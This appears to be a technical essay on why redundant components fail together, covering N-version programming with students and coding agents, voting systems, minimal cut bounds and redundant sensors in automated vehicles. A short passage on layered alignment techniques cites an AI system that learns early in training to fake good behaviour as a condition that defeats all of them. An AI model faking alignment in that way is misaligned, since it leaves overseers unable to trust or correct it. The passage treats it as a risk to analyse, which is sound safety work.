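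Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program.

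The programs were individually quite reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual count was 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations above the expected number.

The difference is even greater for larger groups of programs. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of inputs on which three or more failed would have been less than one.

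The published counts also let us estimate both terms in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. On average across all 351 pairs, both programs failed on about 13 inputs in a million. The product of their failure rates averages only 0.36 in a million, so about 97% of the joint failure probability comes from variation in difficulty. When one program failed, another failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.07% overall.

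Knight and Leveson found that programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so attending the same university does not explain the shared failures. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson attribute the common faults they describe to gaps in the programmers' knowledge rather than to the specification, which they had already revised after an earlier experiment.

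One shared fault was in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. The correlation between these failures is only about 0.40 because the first program failed much more often, but the first program offers no protection when the second fails in this way.

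Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). The original paper limits its conclusion to this one application and acknowledges that the programs, at 327 to 1,004 lines, are much smaller than most real-time systems. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, but the one with the most experience of real-time software made some of the same mistakes as others.

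### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 language models in total, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. Each combination of agent and model wrote one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

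Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, far more than the 115.36 expected if their failures were independent.

This excess, a factor of 3.7, understates the dependence because about three quarters of the coincidences expected under independence involve one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The excess is much larger within a single language. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed on 419 inputs, whereas independence predicts about 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

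Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 pairs they form, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language or the agent often did not change which inputs caused failures. Of the 146 pairs written in two different languages, 81 had identical failures.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points. But if the points form an obtuse triangle, the circle whose diameter is the longest side is smaller and still contains them. A program with this fault gives the wrong answer whenever the given radius lies between the radii of the two circles. These inputs are rare, but a large share of the agents' programs fail on them, which is the kind of variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

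A few other failures came from the specification, which does not make clear how to measure an angle. Two mathematically equivalent methods give different results after the required rounding. Changing the programming language would not remove this ambiguity.

### How much redundancy helps

All of these failures are correlated, but redundancy still made the systems more reliable in both experiments. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculates how often a majority would fail in every possible group of three student programs. Ron and colleagues did the same for all 17,296 groups of three agent-written programs. The table shows failures per million inputs and also includes pairs of student programs, where a pair fails only if both programs do.

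| | One program | Redundant system | Actual improvement | Improvement under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, pairs | 702 | 13 | 54-fold | about 1,900-fold |
| Knight and Leveson, majority of three | 698 | 37 | 19-fold | about 640-fold |
| Ron and colleagues, majority of three | 387.44 | 130.99 | 3-fold | at least 850-fold |

The 3-fold improvement shows that the extra programs are useful, but not that the agents' programs fail independently, since they failed the test of independence. Of the agent-written groups, 68% had no majority failures, while 56% of single programs never failed. Voting also protects against an unlucky choice of program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times.

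The size of the improvement from voting does not carry over from one project to another. Littlewood and colleagues removed the least reliable student programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. The improvement fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after fifteen. In a later NASA-sponsored experiment with 20 programs and simulated sensor faults, voting improved reliability 64-fold in conditions where single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only about 2-fold in the conditions where single programs were most reliable.

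In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) used much larger collections of programs to test whether different sources of code have different difficulty functions. They took thousands of old human submissions to an online programming contest and asked 14 language models to solve the same three problems. They then paired the programs, counting a pair as failed only if both programs failed.

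Their measure is the failure probability of a single program divided by that of a pair. Under independence this ratio is $p/p^2 = 1/p$, so programs that fail once in 10,000 inputs should give a ratio of 10,000. To compare collections at equal reliability, Almeida and colleagues discarded the worst programs until the average failure probability reached a chosen value. For two of the problems, the ratios were:

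| Problem and average failure probability | Two human programs | Two model-written programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one in 10,000 | 168.1 | 3,344.5 | 6,342.3 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, one in 100,000 | 212.0 | 119.3 | 407.1 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs do best on both problems, but on the second they still fail together about 250 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Neither people nor models write more diverse programs in general. On a third problem, finding the prime factors of a factorial, human pairs do better than model-written pairs, with ratios of 2,093 and 1,206 respectively at one failure in 100,000.

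A ratio in the hundreds is weaker evidence of diversity than it seems. After the filtering, most programs in a collection have no failures. If one program in 200 is faulty, and all the faulty ones fail on exactly the same inputs, the ratio is still 200, because a pair can fail only if both programs are faulty. Much of the benefit then comes from the chance that the second program has no faults, rather than from differences between faults.

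The 3n+1 problem shows how two difficulty functions can differ. The program receives two integers and must find the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule produces from any starting number between them. Before the filtering, human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs, while programs written by commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time on the same inputs. The first integer is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of the inputs. The likely explanation is that many people wrote a loop that counts up from the first integer to the second, which never runs when the first is larger.

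Programs by commercial models rarely failed on any of the 5,000 inputs, so their difficulty function is almost flat, and a flat difficulty function gives a covariance near zero. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trouble with the same 3,725 inputs as people did. Overlooking the same case therefore matters more than whether the author is a human or a machine.

The benefit also depends on taking one program from each source. When Almeida and colleagues drew both programs at random from a combined collection for the 3n+1 problem, the ratio was only 560.6, because some pairs consisted of two human programs. Eckhardt and Lee's model applies to such random draws, since Littlewood and Miller's formula requires one version from each method.

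In some collections of programs for the 3n+1 problem, mixed pairs were more reliable than independence predicts, as Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. The most extreme ratio was over 2.9 million, for a human program paired with one by an open-weight model. Independence would give 100,000 at the same failure probability. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because the human program accounts for almost all of the pair's reliability. They also warn that when few faulty programs remain in a collection, a single type of fault can dominate and inflate the ratio. The results show that negative covariance can occur between real programs, but they give little reason to expect it in a new project.

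An engineer who wants to multiply the failure probabilities of two versions therefore needs evidence that those particular versions fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can supply this evidence for the most demanding reliability targets, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

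### Layers of AI alignment

The same model applies to AI alignment techniques, which are meant to stop AI systems from causing harm. Several techniques form a parallel system if each would be enough by itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 0.1 if they always fail together. The conditions under which an AI system is developed take the place of the input. If there is a 1% chance of conditions that defeat every technique, such as a system that learns early in training to fake good behaviour, adding more techniques of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 1%. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven such conditions. They judge that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback,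 and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one share almost all their weaknesses. By contrast, they find that debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations, share only one weakness: both could fail if a system generalises from its training in a dangerous way. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It identifies conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, but it contains no measured failure rates that could be used to calculate a covariance.

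## Voting and mixed architectures

Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning about hard inputs also applies to voting systems, which lie between the series and parallel extremes. Suppose identical modules fail independently given the conditions of a demand, and let $Q$ be the probability that a module fails under those conditions. $Q$ is the difficulty function for programs, and it might depend on the weather for sensors. The average of $Q$ over all demands is the marginal failure probability $p$.

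Let $h(q)$ be the system's failure probability when its modules fail independently with probability $q$. The true risk is the average of $h(Q)$ over the conditions, but assuming independence gives $h(p)$, the risk at the average rate. By Jensen's inequality, the true risk is at least $h(p)$ if $h$ is convex (bends upwards) and at most $h(p)$ if $h$ is concave.

For $n$ modules in series the curve is $1-(1-q)^n$, which is concave, and for $n$ in parallel it is $q^n$, which is convex. A two-out-of-three vote fails when at least two modules fail, so its curve is

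$$h(q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3, \qquad h''(q) = 6 - 12q$$

This curve is convex below $q = 1/2$ and concave above.

Suppose the failure rate is 0.001 on 90% of demands and 0.091 on the other 10%, perhaps in heavy rain. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01. For three modules this gives:

| Three modules | Assuming independence | True risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series (fails if any fails) | 0.029701 | 0.027588 | −0.002113 |
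| Two-out-of-three vote | 0.000298 | 0.002336 | +0.002038 |
| Parallel (fails if all fail) | 0.000001 | 0.000075 | +0.000074 |

Assuming independence makes the series estimate about 8% too high and the voting estimate too low by a factor of nearly 8. When failures are rare, a vote behaves much like a parallel pair, because it fails when any two of its modules fail. Two modules in parallel have a true risk of 0.00083, which is also about 8 times the 0.0001 found by multiplying their failure probabilities. Almost all of the vote's failures happen in the rain.

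The differences in the table sum to zero, apart from rounding. As with two modules, the risks always add up to the average number of failed modules, here 0.03, because a demand on which m modules fail counts towards m of the three risks. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (Torrado, 2026) proves this balance for any number of components with the same lifetime distribution. Dependence can therefore shift risk from one k-out-of-n system to another, but it cannot make all of them safer or all of them more dangerous.

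### Where the verdict changes

The failure probability of a two-out-of-three vote, $h$, is a convex function of the module failure rate $Q$ only below one half, and $Q$ may exceed one half in some conditions even if its average, $p$, is low. If $p$ is at most 1/4, the average of $h(Q)$ still cannot fall below $h(p)$, because the tangent to the curve at $p$ stays on or below the curve from 0 to 1. The average can fall below $h(p)$ when $p$ is above 1/4. For example, if each module fails with probability 0.25 on 80% of demands and always fails on the other 20%, then $p$ is 0.4 and the vote fails with probability 0.325, less than the 0.352 expected under independence.

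Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give the second derivative for a general vote. Translated into failures, a system that fails when at least $m$ of its $n$ modules fail has a convex curve below

$$q = \frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

and a concave one above. This point is 0 for a series system and 1 for a parallel system. For a system of 100 modules that tolerates one failure, it is 1/99, or about 0.01. With the same dry and rainy rates as before, such a system fails with probability 0.104, while independence predicts 0.264. Like the two-out-of-three vote, it survives any single failure, but here the assumption of independence is conservative. In rain it almost always fails anyway, and in dry weather it benefits from a rate far below the average.

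Jensen's argument assumes that the modules are equally reliable and fail independently given the conditions. Association is enough to determine whether the independence assumption overstates or understates risk in series and parallel systems, but not in voting systems. Suppose that in 100,000 demands all three modules fail together on 20, each fails alone on 980, and no other failures occur. Each module then has a failure probability of 0.01. These failures violate the FKG lattice condition, because two modules never fail without the third. They are still associated, because all nine of the covariances that determine association for three modules are positive. Independence predicts that at least two modules fail on about 30 demands, but they do so on only 20, so the estimate is conservative.

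An engineer shouldn't count on dependence between modules to lower the risk of a two-out-of-three vote. For three associated modules with the same small failure probability, the risk can't be much below two thirds of the estimate that assumes independence, but it can be far above it. If each module failed with probability 0.01 and all three always failed together, the risk would be 0.01, about 34 times the estimate. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that pairwise correlations don't determine the risk of such a vote.

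The risk of a two-out-of-three vote is at most $1.5p$, however the module failures depend on each other, because each failure of the vote involves at least two module failures and there are only $3p$ module failures per demand on average. The risk reaches this limit if exactly two modules fail whenever any do, which makes the vote less reliable than a single module. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the corresponding limit for weighted votes of any size as twice the average error of the members.

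### What more voters can achieve

If we keep adding modules to a majority vote, the share that fails on a demand approaches $Q$. The vote then fails only in conditions where $Q$ is above one half. In the example, $Q$ never exceeds 0.091, so a vote with enough modules would almost never fail.

In Li and Hai's model there is no such ceiling. Each voter errs when a normally distributed score crosses a threshold, and part of that score is common to all voters. Now and then the common part is bad enough to push the error rate above one half. If each voter has error probability $e$ below one half and the scores have correlation $\rho$, an infinitely large majority still errs with probability

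$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

To estimate such correlations, Li and Hai asked 28 language models to approve or reject items in four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, program code and the truthfulness of answers. Among open-weight models from different families, the average correlation between scores was about 0.6. The correlation between the errors themselves is lower, because an error depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the correlations Li and Hai measured would leave between 21% and 90% of a single voter's error, however many voters there were. Asking one model three times and taking the majority hardly helped, because its repeated answers were nearly identical.

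Voting also had limited benefit for the 48 agent-written programs described in the previous section. It protected against the very worst program, but Ron and colleagues report that at the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times in a million and groups of three still failed 419 times. Two of the three programs in those groups probably had the same fault, which a majority vote cannot correct.

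### Missed obstacles and false alarms

Two sensors that can each trigger braking form a parallel system for missed obstacles and a series system for false alarms. In this example, each sensor misses an obstacle with probability 0.001 in dry weather and 0.091 in rain, and raises a false alarm on a stretch of empty road with the same probabilities. It is raining for 10% of the obstacles and 10% of the empty stretches. The table gives the true risk, with the estimate under independence in brackets.

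| The vehicle brakes if | Missed obstacle | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports | 0.00083 (0.0001) | 0.0192 (0.0199) |
| Both of two sensors report | 0.0192 (0.0199) | 0.00083 (0.0001) |
| At least two of three sensors report | 0.0023 (0.0003) | 0.0023 (0.0003) |

With the either-sensor rule, assuming independence understates the risk of misses and overstates the risk of false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses both errors. Whether the assumption is safe for a given vehicle therefore depends on which type of failure is being assessed.

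Two-out-of-three voting, which BMW's published example also uses for hard braking, protects against both missed obstacles and false alarms, but assuming independence understates the risk of each. The vote misses an obstacle if two sensors miss it and raises a false alarm if two sensors raise one, so either error requires two sensors to fail together.

The dependence can differ between the two kinds of error. Fog may make sensors miss the same pedestrian without making them detect the same nonexistent pedestrian. Li and Hai therefore estimated one set of correlations for items that the models should approve and another for items that they should reject. They then used half of the items to choose how many models must approve an item, given the losses from wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and tested the choice on the other half. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing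 the number assuming independence reduced the loss to 52.50, and including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77.

Most of the improvement came from accounting for the costs, which an engineer can do even with the wrong dependence model. But the two models led to different voting rules in about 41% of cases. It is also much easier to choose a reasonable rule than to estimate a small risk reliably.

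### The minimal cut bound

Most real systems contain both series and parallel parts. In a vehicle with two perception channels, one planner and one controller, assuming independence understates the risk from the channels but may overstate the combined risk from the planner and controller. Huseby and Dahl conclude that, for an arbitrary structure, one cannot say for certain what effect wrongly assuming independence will have.

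We can still get a conservative estimate from the system's minimal cuts. A *minimal cut* is a set of modules that brings the system down if all of them fail, but not if only some of them do. The vehicle has three: the two channels together, the planner alone and the controller alone. A two-out-of-three vote also has three, one for each pair of modules. A coherent system, which a further module failure can never repair, works exactly when every minimal cut contains at least one working module. We can therefore treat it as a series system whose parts are the cuts.

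Let $C_1, \dots, C_m$ be the minimal cuts. The *minimal cut bound* of Esary and colleagues states that if the module failures are associated, then

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} \big(1 - P(\text{all modules in } C_j \text{ fail})\big)$$

A cut fails when all its modules fail. This is a non-decreasing function of the module failures, so the cut failures are associated too, even when cuts share modules. The inequality for series systems then applies to the cuts, which completes the proof. Positive orthant dependence would not be enough, because in the earlier example of an essential module and a redundant pair, this formula gives 0.65 although the true risk is 0.66.

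Each probability inside the formula must be the true probability that the whole cut fails. When failures are associated, the product of the modules' failure probabilities is usually smaller than this, and using it may mean that the result is no longer a bound. Huseby and Dahl's proof shows that multiplying success probabilities across cuts requires only association, but multiplying failure probabilities within a cut requires independence. Shinmori, Ohi and Nishida (1990), in *Stochastic Bounds for Generalized Systems in Reliability Theory*, make the same distinction for systems whose parts can be partly degraded, including cases where neither of two degraded states is better than the other.

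### A vehicle with two channels

Suppose each perception channel fails with probability 0.001 and the correlation between their failures is 0.1. The planner and the controller each fail with probability 0.0001. The probability that both channels fail is

$$0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0.0001009$$

This is about as large as the planner's failure probability, whereas independence would make it a hundred times smaller. The two calculations are:

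$$\text{all modules independent:}\quad 1 - (1 - 0.000001)(1-0.0001)^2 \approx 0.000201$$

$$\text{minimal cut bound:}\quad 1 - (1 - 0.0001009)(1-0.0001)^2 \approx 0.000301$$

If the planner and the controller fail independently of each other and of the channels, the bound is exact, and the true risk is about 1.5 times the estimate that assumes all modules fail independently. This error is much smaller than the factor of 100 for the channels alone because the planner and the controller contribute most of the estimated risk.

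The product can also be nearly right or too high. If the planner and the controller always fail on the same demands, but independently of the channels, the true risk falls to about 0.000201, because the overlap between their failures almost exactly offsets the extra joint failures of the channels. If instead a power dropout stops all four modules and accounts for nearly every planner failure, controller failure and joint channel failure, the true risk is only about 0.0001, half the product. The minimal cut bound is conservative in all three cases.

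As in a pure series system, we could add the probabilities instead. The three cut failure probabilities sum to 0.0003009, an upper bound that holds without association and exceeds the bound from association by only 0.00000003. Assuming association therefore tightens the bound very little here. The main difficulty is finding the joint failure probability of the two channels, which neither method gives.

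Without that joint probability, an engineer can claim little benefit from the redundancy. Huseby and Dahl also give bounds that need only association and the marginal probabilities. These are based on *minimal paths*, the smallest sets of modules that can keep the system working. One such path is the camera, the planner and the controller. The vehicle fails no more often than a system with these three alone, which limits its failure probability to 0.0012, four times the minimal cut bound. This limit includes no benefit from the lidar.

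### How tight the bound is

In the two-out-of-three vote with dry and rainy failure rates, each pair of modules fails together with probability 0.000829. This gives a minimal cut bound of 0.00248, about 6% above the true risk of 0.00234. The engineer can compute the bound from data on pairs of modules alone, but those data do not determine the true risk.

Esary and colleagues tested the bound on a two-out-of-three system with independent, repairable components. The mission lasted as long as a component's average time to failure. When repairs took a hundredth of that time on average, the system had a 0.945 probability of completing the mission without failing, and the bound gave 0.944. When repairs took a tenth of that time, the figures were 0.682 and 0.650.

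The minimal cut upper bound is a poor approximation when components can fail simultaneously. If all three modules in a two-out-of-three vote fail on the same 1% of demands, each pair of modules is a cut with a failure probability of 0.01. The bound then gives 0.0297, almost three times the true risk, because it counts one shared event as three separate pair failures. It still errs on the safe side, whereas the independence estimate of 0.000298 understates the risk.

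### Errors that cancel

None of this applies if a further failure can repair the system. Suppose a vehicle's perception module places the car half a metre too far to the left, so that the controller steers it out of its lane. A steering fault that pulls half a metre to the left would have the same effect in the other direction. If both happen at once, the errors cancel and the car stays in its lane. The car leaves its lane only if exactly one module fails, with probability

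$$p_1 + p_2 - 2\,P(\text{both fail})$$

This is a *non-coherent system*. It works when both modules work and when both fail, so a second module failure can make a failed system work again.

When two failures can cancel out, combining the system with other modules can reverse the usual verdicts on whether assuming independence overstates or understates risk. Suppose perception and steering fail independently, each with probability 0.1, and a monitor fails only if both do, which has probability 0.01. All three module failures are associated. But the car leaves its lane only when exactly one of perception and steering fails, so a lane departure and a monitor failure never happen on the same demand.

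If either event counts as a system failure, the true risk is 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. Treating the two events as independent gives 0.1882, so the series product understates the risk. If the system fails only when both events happen, the true risk is zero and the product is 0.0018, so the parallel product overstates the risk. Both results are the opposite of what association guarantees for coherent systems.

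Voting rules can also be non-coherent. Li and Hai show that when voters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a large majority. The best rule for a very large committee may therefore accept an item that most members approve but reject one that nearly all approve. Under such a rule, if more members mistakenly approve a bad item, the committee could switch from accepting it to correctly rejecting it.

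An engineer can restore a valid upper bound on the failure probability by ignoring cancellation and counting every demand on which perception or steering fails as a system failure. This treats the lane-keeping system as a series system, which fails at least as often. If the two modules fail independently with probability 0.01, the estimate rises only from 0.0198 to 0.0199. The overestimate is larger if one wrong calibration value causes both errors every time, because the car then never leaves its lane but the estimate is 0.01. Ignoring cancellation is still useful in that case, because a mechanic who corrected only the steering would leave the perception error with nothing to cancel it.

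## Redundant sensing in automated driving

Adding another type of sensor can help a vehicle detect more pedestrians, even if no one knows how often its sensors fail together. Developers have also used redundant sensors to argue that they need less test driving, but that argument depends on a numerical upper bound on the rate of these joint failures.

### Approximate independence

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua made this argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), written for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and automated driving systems. Their target is at most one safety-critical sensing mistake in $10^9$ hours of driving. That is a thousand times stricter than the fatal accident rate of human drivers in the United States, which is about one per million hours. Testing the target directly would require recording a year of driving by 3.3 million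 cars.

They count both missed dangers (*misses*) and false alarms (*ghosts*). Ghosts matter because a car that brakes hard at speed for no reason may be hit from behind.

The proposed system has three subsystems, each based on a different technology, and follows the majority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not assume that the subsystems fail independently. They call two failures *one-sided c-approximately independent* if

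$$P(F_1 \cap F_2) \le c\,p_1 p_2$$

The condition is one-sided because it limits only how far the probability of joint failure can exceed the product of the individual failure probabilities. Failures that coincide less often than independence predicts satisfy it with $c = 1$.

The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each subsystem has a miss probability of at most $p$ per hour. Each of the three pairs then misses together with probability at most $cp^2$, so the majority misses with probability at most $3cp^2$. The same holds for ghosts, and the sum is

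$$P(\text{miss or ghost}) \le 6\,c\,p^2$$

This is the union bound applied to pairs of subsystems, so it holds no matter how often all three fail together. With $c = 1$, the bound meets the target if each subsystem has at most one miss and one ghost in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer can test each subsystem separately on roughly $10^5$ examples instead of testing the whole system on $10^9$.

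### What c has to be

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on $c$. If each subsystem has exactly one miss and one ghost per 100,000 hours, the bound meets the target only if $c$ is at most about 1.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.000007. At a correlation of 0.1, $c$ would be about 10,000 and the bound would be 6,000 times the target.

A developer can compensate for a larger $c$ by building better subsystems and testing them for longer:

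| $c$ | Average hours each subsystem needs between misses, and between ghosts | Corresponding correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 245,000 | 0.00004 |
| 100 | 775,000 | 0.00013 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 million | 0.0013 |

The required hours grow only with the square root of $c$, so the argument can still hold with some dependence. Suppose the subsystems fail only in the same 1% of driving hours, perhaps in heavy snow, but fail independently of each other within those hours. Then $c$ is 100, and testing each subsystem still takes less than a thousandth of the hours needed to test the whole system directly.

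The argument fails if a shared cause can disable two subsystems at once. If this happens once in 10 million hours, the vote fails a hundred times more often than the target allows, however reliable the subsystems are otherwise. A 100,000-hour test has a 1% chance of including such an event. If it did occur, separate tests would record it as an ordinary failure of one subsystem, because they do not count joint failures.

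Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support their assumption with physical reasoning and give no measured value of $c$. Bad weather affects cameras but has little effect on radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. They acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the resulting mistakes differ. A camera may miss an object, while lidar may report an object that isn't there because airborne particles reflect its pulses.

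*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026), a taxonomy of faults in the sensors that observe a vehicle's surroundings, lists fog as a cause of both reduced range in lidar and lost contrast in cameras. Both sensors miss a pedestrian who is beyond their reduced ranges, even if the lidar also reports ghost objects.

### Subsystems that can drive alone

Intel, which then owned Mobileye, published a version of the argument without the factor $c$. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, describes a vehicle with one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Each should average 10,000 hours between sensing failures that could make the car drive unsafely. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one joint failure in $10^8$ hours, ten times better than Weast's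 goal of one in $10^7$. Weast estimates that a fleet of 100 vehicles could collect the evidence for one subsystem in a few months.

The tenfold margin leaves little room for dependence. If one in 1,000 camera failures coincided with a failure of the radar and lidar subsystem, the vehicle would only just meet the goal. If one in 100 did, the vehicle would average a million hours between joint failures, a tenth of the goal.

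Weast calls the subsystems independent because each could drive the car without the other. A conventional design, which combines all the sensors into one picture, may stop working properly when mud covers a camera. Separating the subsystems keeps a fault in one from depriving the other of data. But both could still fail in the same snowstorm, so the separation does not justify multiplying their failure rates.

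*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), from Clausthal University of Technology, uses "independent" in a similar way to describe two perception paths, one based on AI models and the other on fixed geometric rules. The different methods protect against failures on objects that the AI models never encountered in training. But the geometric path uses lidar, and the AI path can use it too, so a dirty lidar cover could degrade both.

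### BMW's three channels

BMW's published framework begins with independence and then adds dependence. In an introductory example by Werling and colleagues, testers record 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians. The three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Dividing misses by encounters would give the best channel a failure probability of zero, which 1,000 encounters cannot justify. Werling and colleagues instead estimate each failure probability as

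$$\frac{\text{misses} + 1}{\text{encounters} + 2}$$

The estimate of each channel's failure probability is the average of its possible values after the test, assuming all values between 0 and 1 were equally plausible beforehand. The three estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels fail independently, a two-out-of-three vote fails with probability $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. A tester who treated the system as a black box would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the calculation reduces the data needed by a factor of roughly 100. The numbers are illustrative, and Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis.

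The same 1,000 encounters also provide direct evidence about how often the vote fails. The channels' counts of 0, 1 and 2 misses are consistent with either one failure or none. If the pedestrian that one channel missed was among the two that another missed, the vote failed once, and the formula gives a failure probability of 2/1002, about 180 times the estimate that assumes independence. If the misses did not overlap, the vote never failed, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure probability is below about 0.003.

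Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of channels would make the vote fail about 26 to 52 times as often as estimated, depending on how often all three channels fail together.

To account for dependence, Werling and colleagues analyse each dangerous scenario separately. One is a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background, so an average over all traffic would hide a weakness that the two channels share. Estimating each channel's performance separately for stationary vehicles removes this source of dependence from the calculation.

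Engineers then test which conditions affect the channels and connect them in a *Bayesian network*, a graph with arrows from conditions to the variables that depend on them. They include even weak influences that affect several channels, because these may change the overall risk.

If the engineers can identify a shared cause of complete misses, they divide the test data by that cause. Suppose all the misses in the introductory example happened in 100 encounters in the rain. Applying the formula to wet and dry encounters separately gives the vote a failure probability of about 0.001 in rain and 0.000004 in dry weather. The weighted average is 0.00011, ten times the original estimate.

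This method still assumes that channels fail independently within each group, so it cannot account for causes that nobody has identified. Dividing the data also leaves less evidence in each group. A channel with no misses in ten encounters gets an estimated failure probability of 1/12. Werling and colleagues note that reliability engineers have standard models for dependent failures, but that the dependence parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures.

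Late detections are more common than complete misses and easier to model. In the example of the partly blocked lane, at higher speeds all three channels tend to detect the obstacle at shorter distances, and the vehicle needs more distance to stop. The simulated injury rate is about ten times the total allowed. Werling and colleagues respond by limiting how much faster the vehicle may drive than traffic in neighbouring lanes. Having identified speed as a shared cause, they can reduce its effect without knowing the exact correlation between the channels.

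All three channels use the vehicle's own speed to calculate a safe distance, and the system also needs an estimate of where the lane is. Werling and colleagues ignore errors in both to keep the example simple. If the measured speed were too low, every channel could calculate too short a distance and brake too late.

### Networks trained separately

BMW trains the neural networks in its sensor channels on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. Gottschalk and colleagues tested how well this works on much simpler tasks. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset or objects in the small photographs of CIFAR10. They varied whether the two networks had the same training data, the same architecture and the same method of setting their initial weights. The correlations between the networks' errors were:

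| | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the same | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Same data, different architecture and initialisation | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different data, same architecture and initialisation | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Everything different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only separate training data made much difference. Even when everything differed, the results imply that one network was wrong on about 62% of the letters the other got wrong, compared with about 10% of all letters. The separate training sets were also two halves of one dataset, so a kind of handwriting missing from one half was probably rare in the other.

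Some images might be hard for every network, as Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function would suggest. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore grouped the images by how uncertain the networks were about them. If uncertainty fully captured difficulty, the errors within each group would be independent. But the correlation between errors was close to 1 for the images the networks were most confident about, and still about 0.25 for those they were least confident about.

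They also tried to train networks to make different errors. When one network was wrong, training penalised the other for giving a high probability to the same wrong answer. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. The strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%, and a low correlation is of little use if the networks fail more often as a result. Another penalty made the correlation negative, yet improved combined performance even less.

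Five ordinary networks were all wrong on about 4% of letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about one letter in 400,000, at the accuracy that Gottschalk and colleagues used for comparison.

Five networks each received a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, to imitate different sensors. The average correlation fell to about 0.25, but all five networks still failed on about 3% of digits, roughly 30 times the product of their individual error rates. The special training gave no further benefit.

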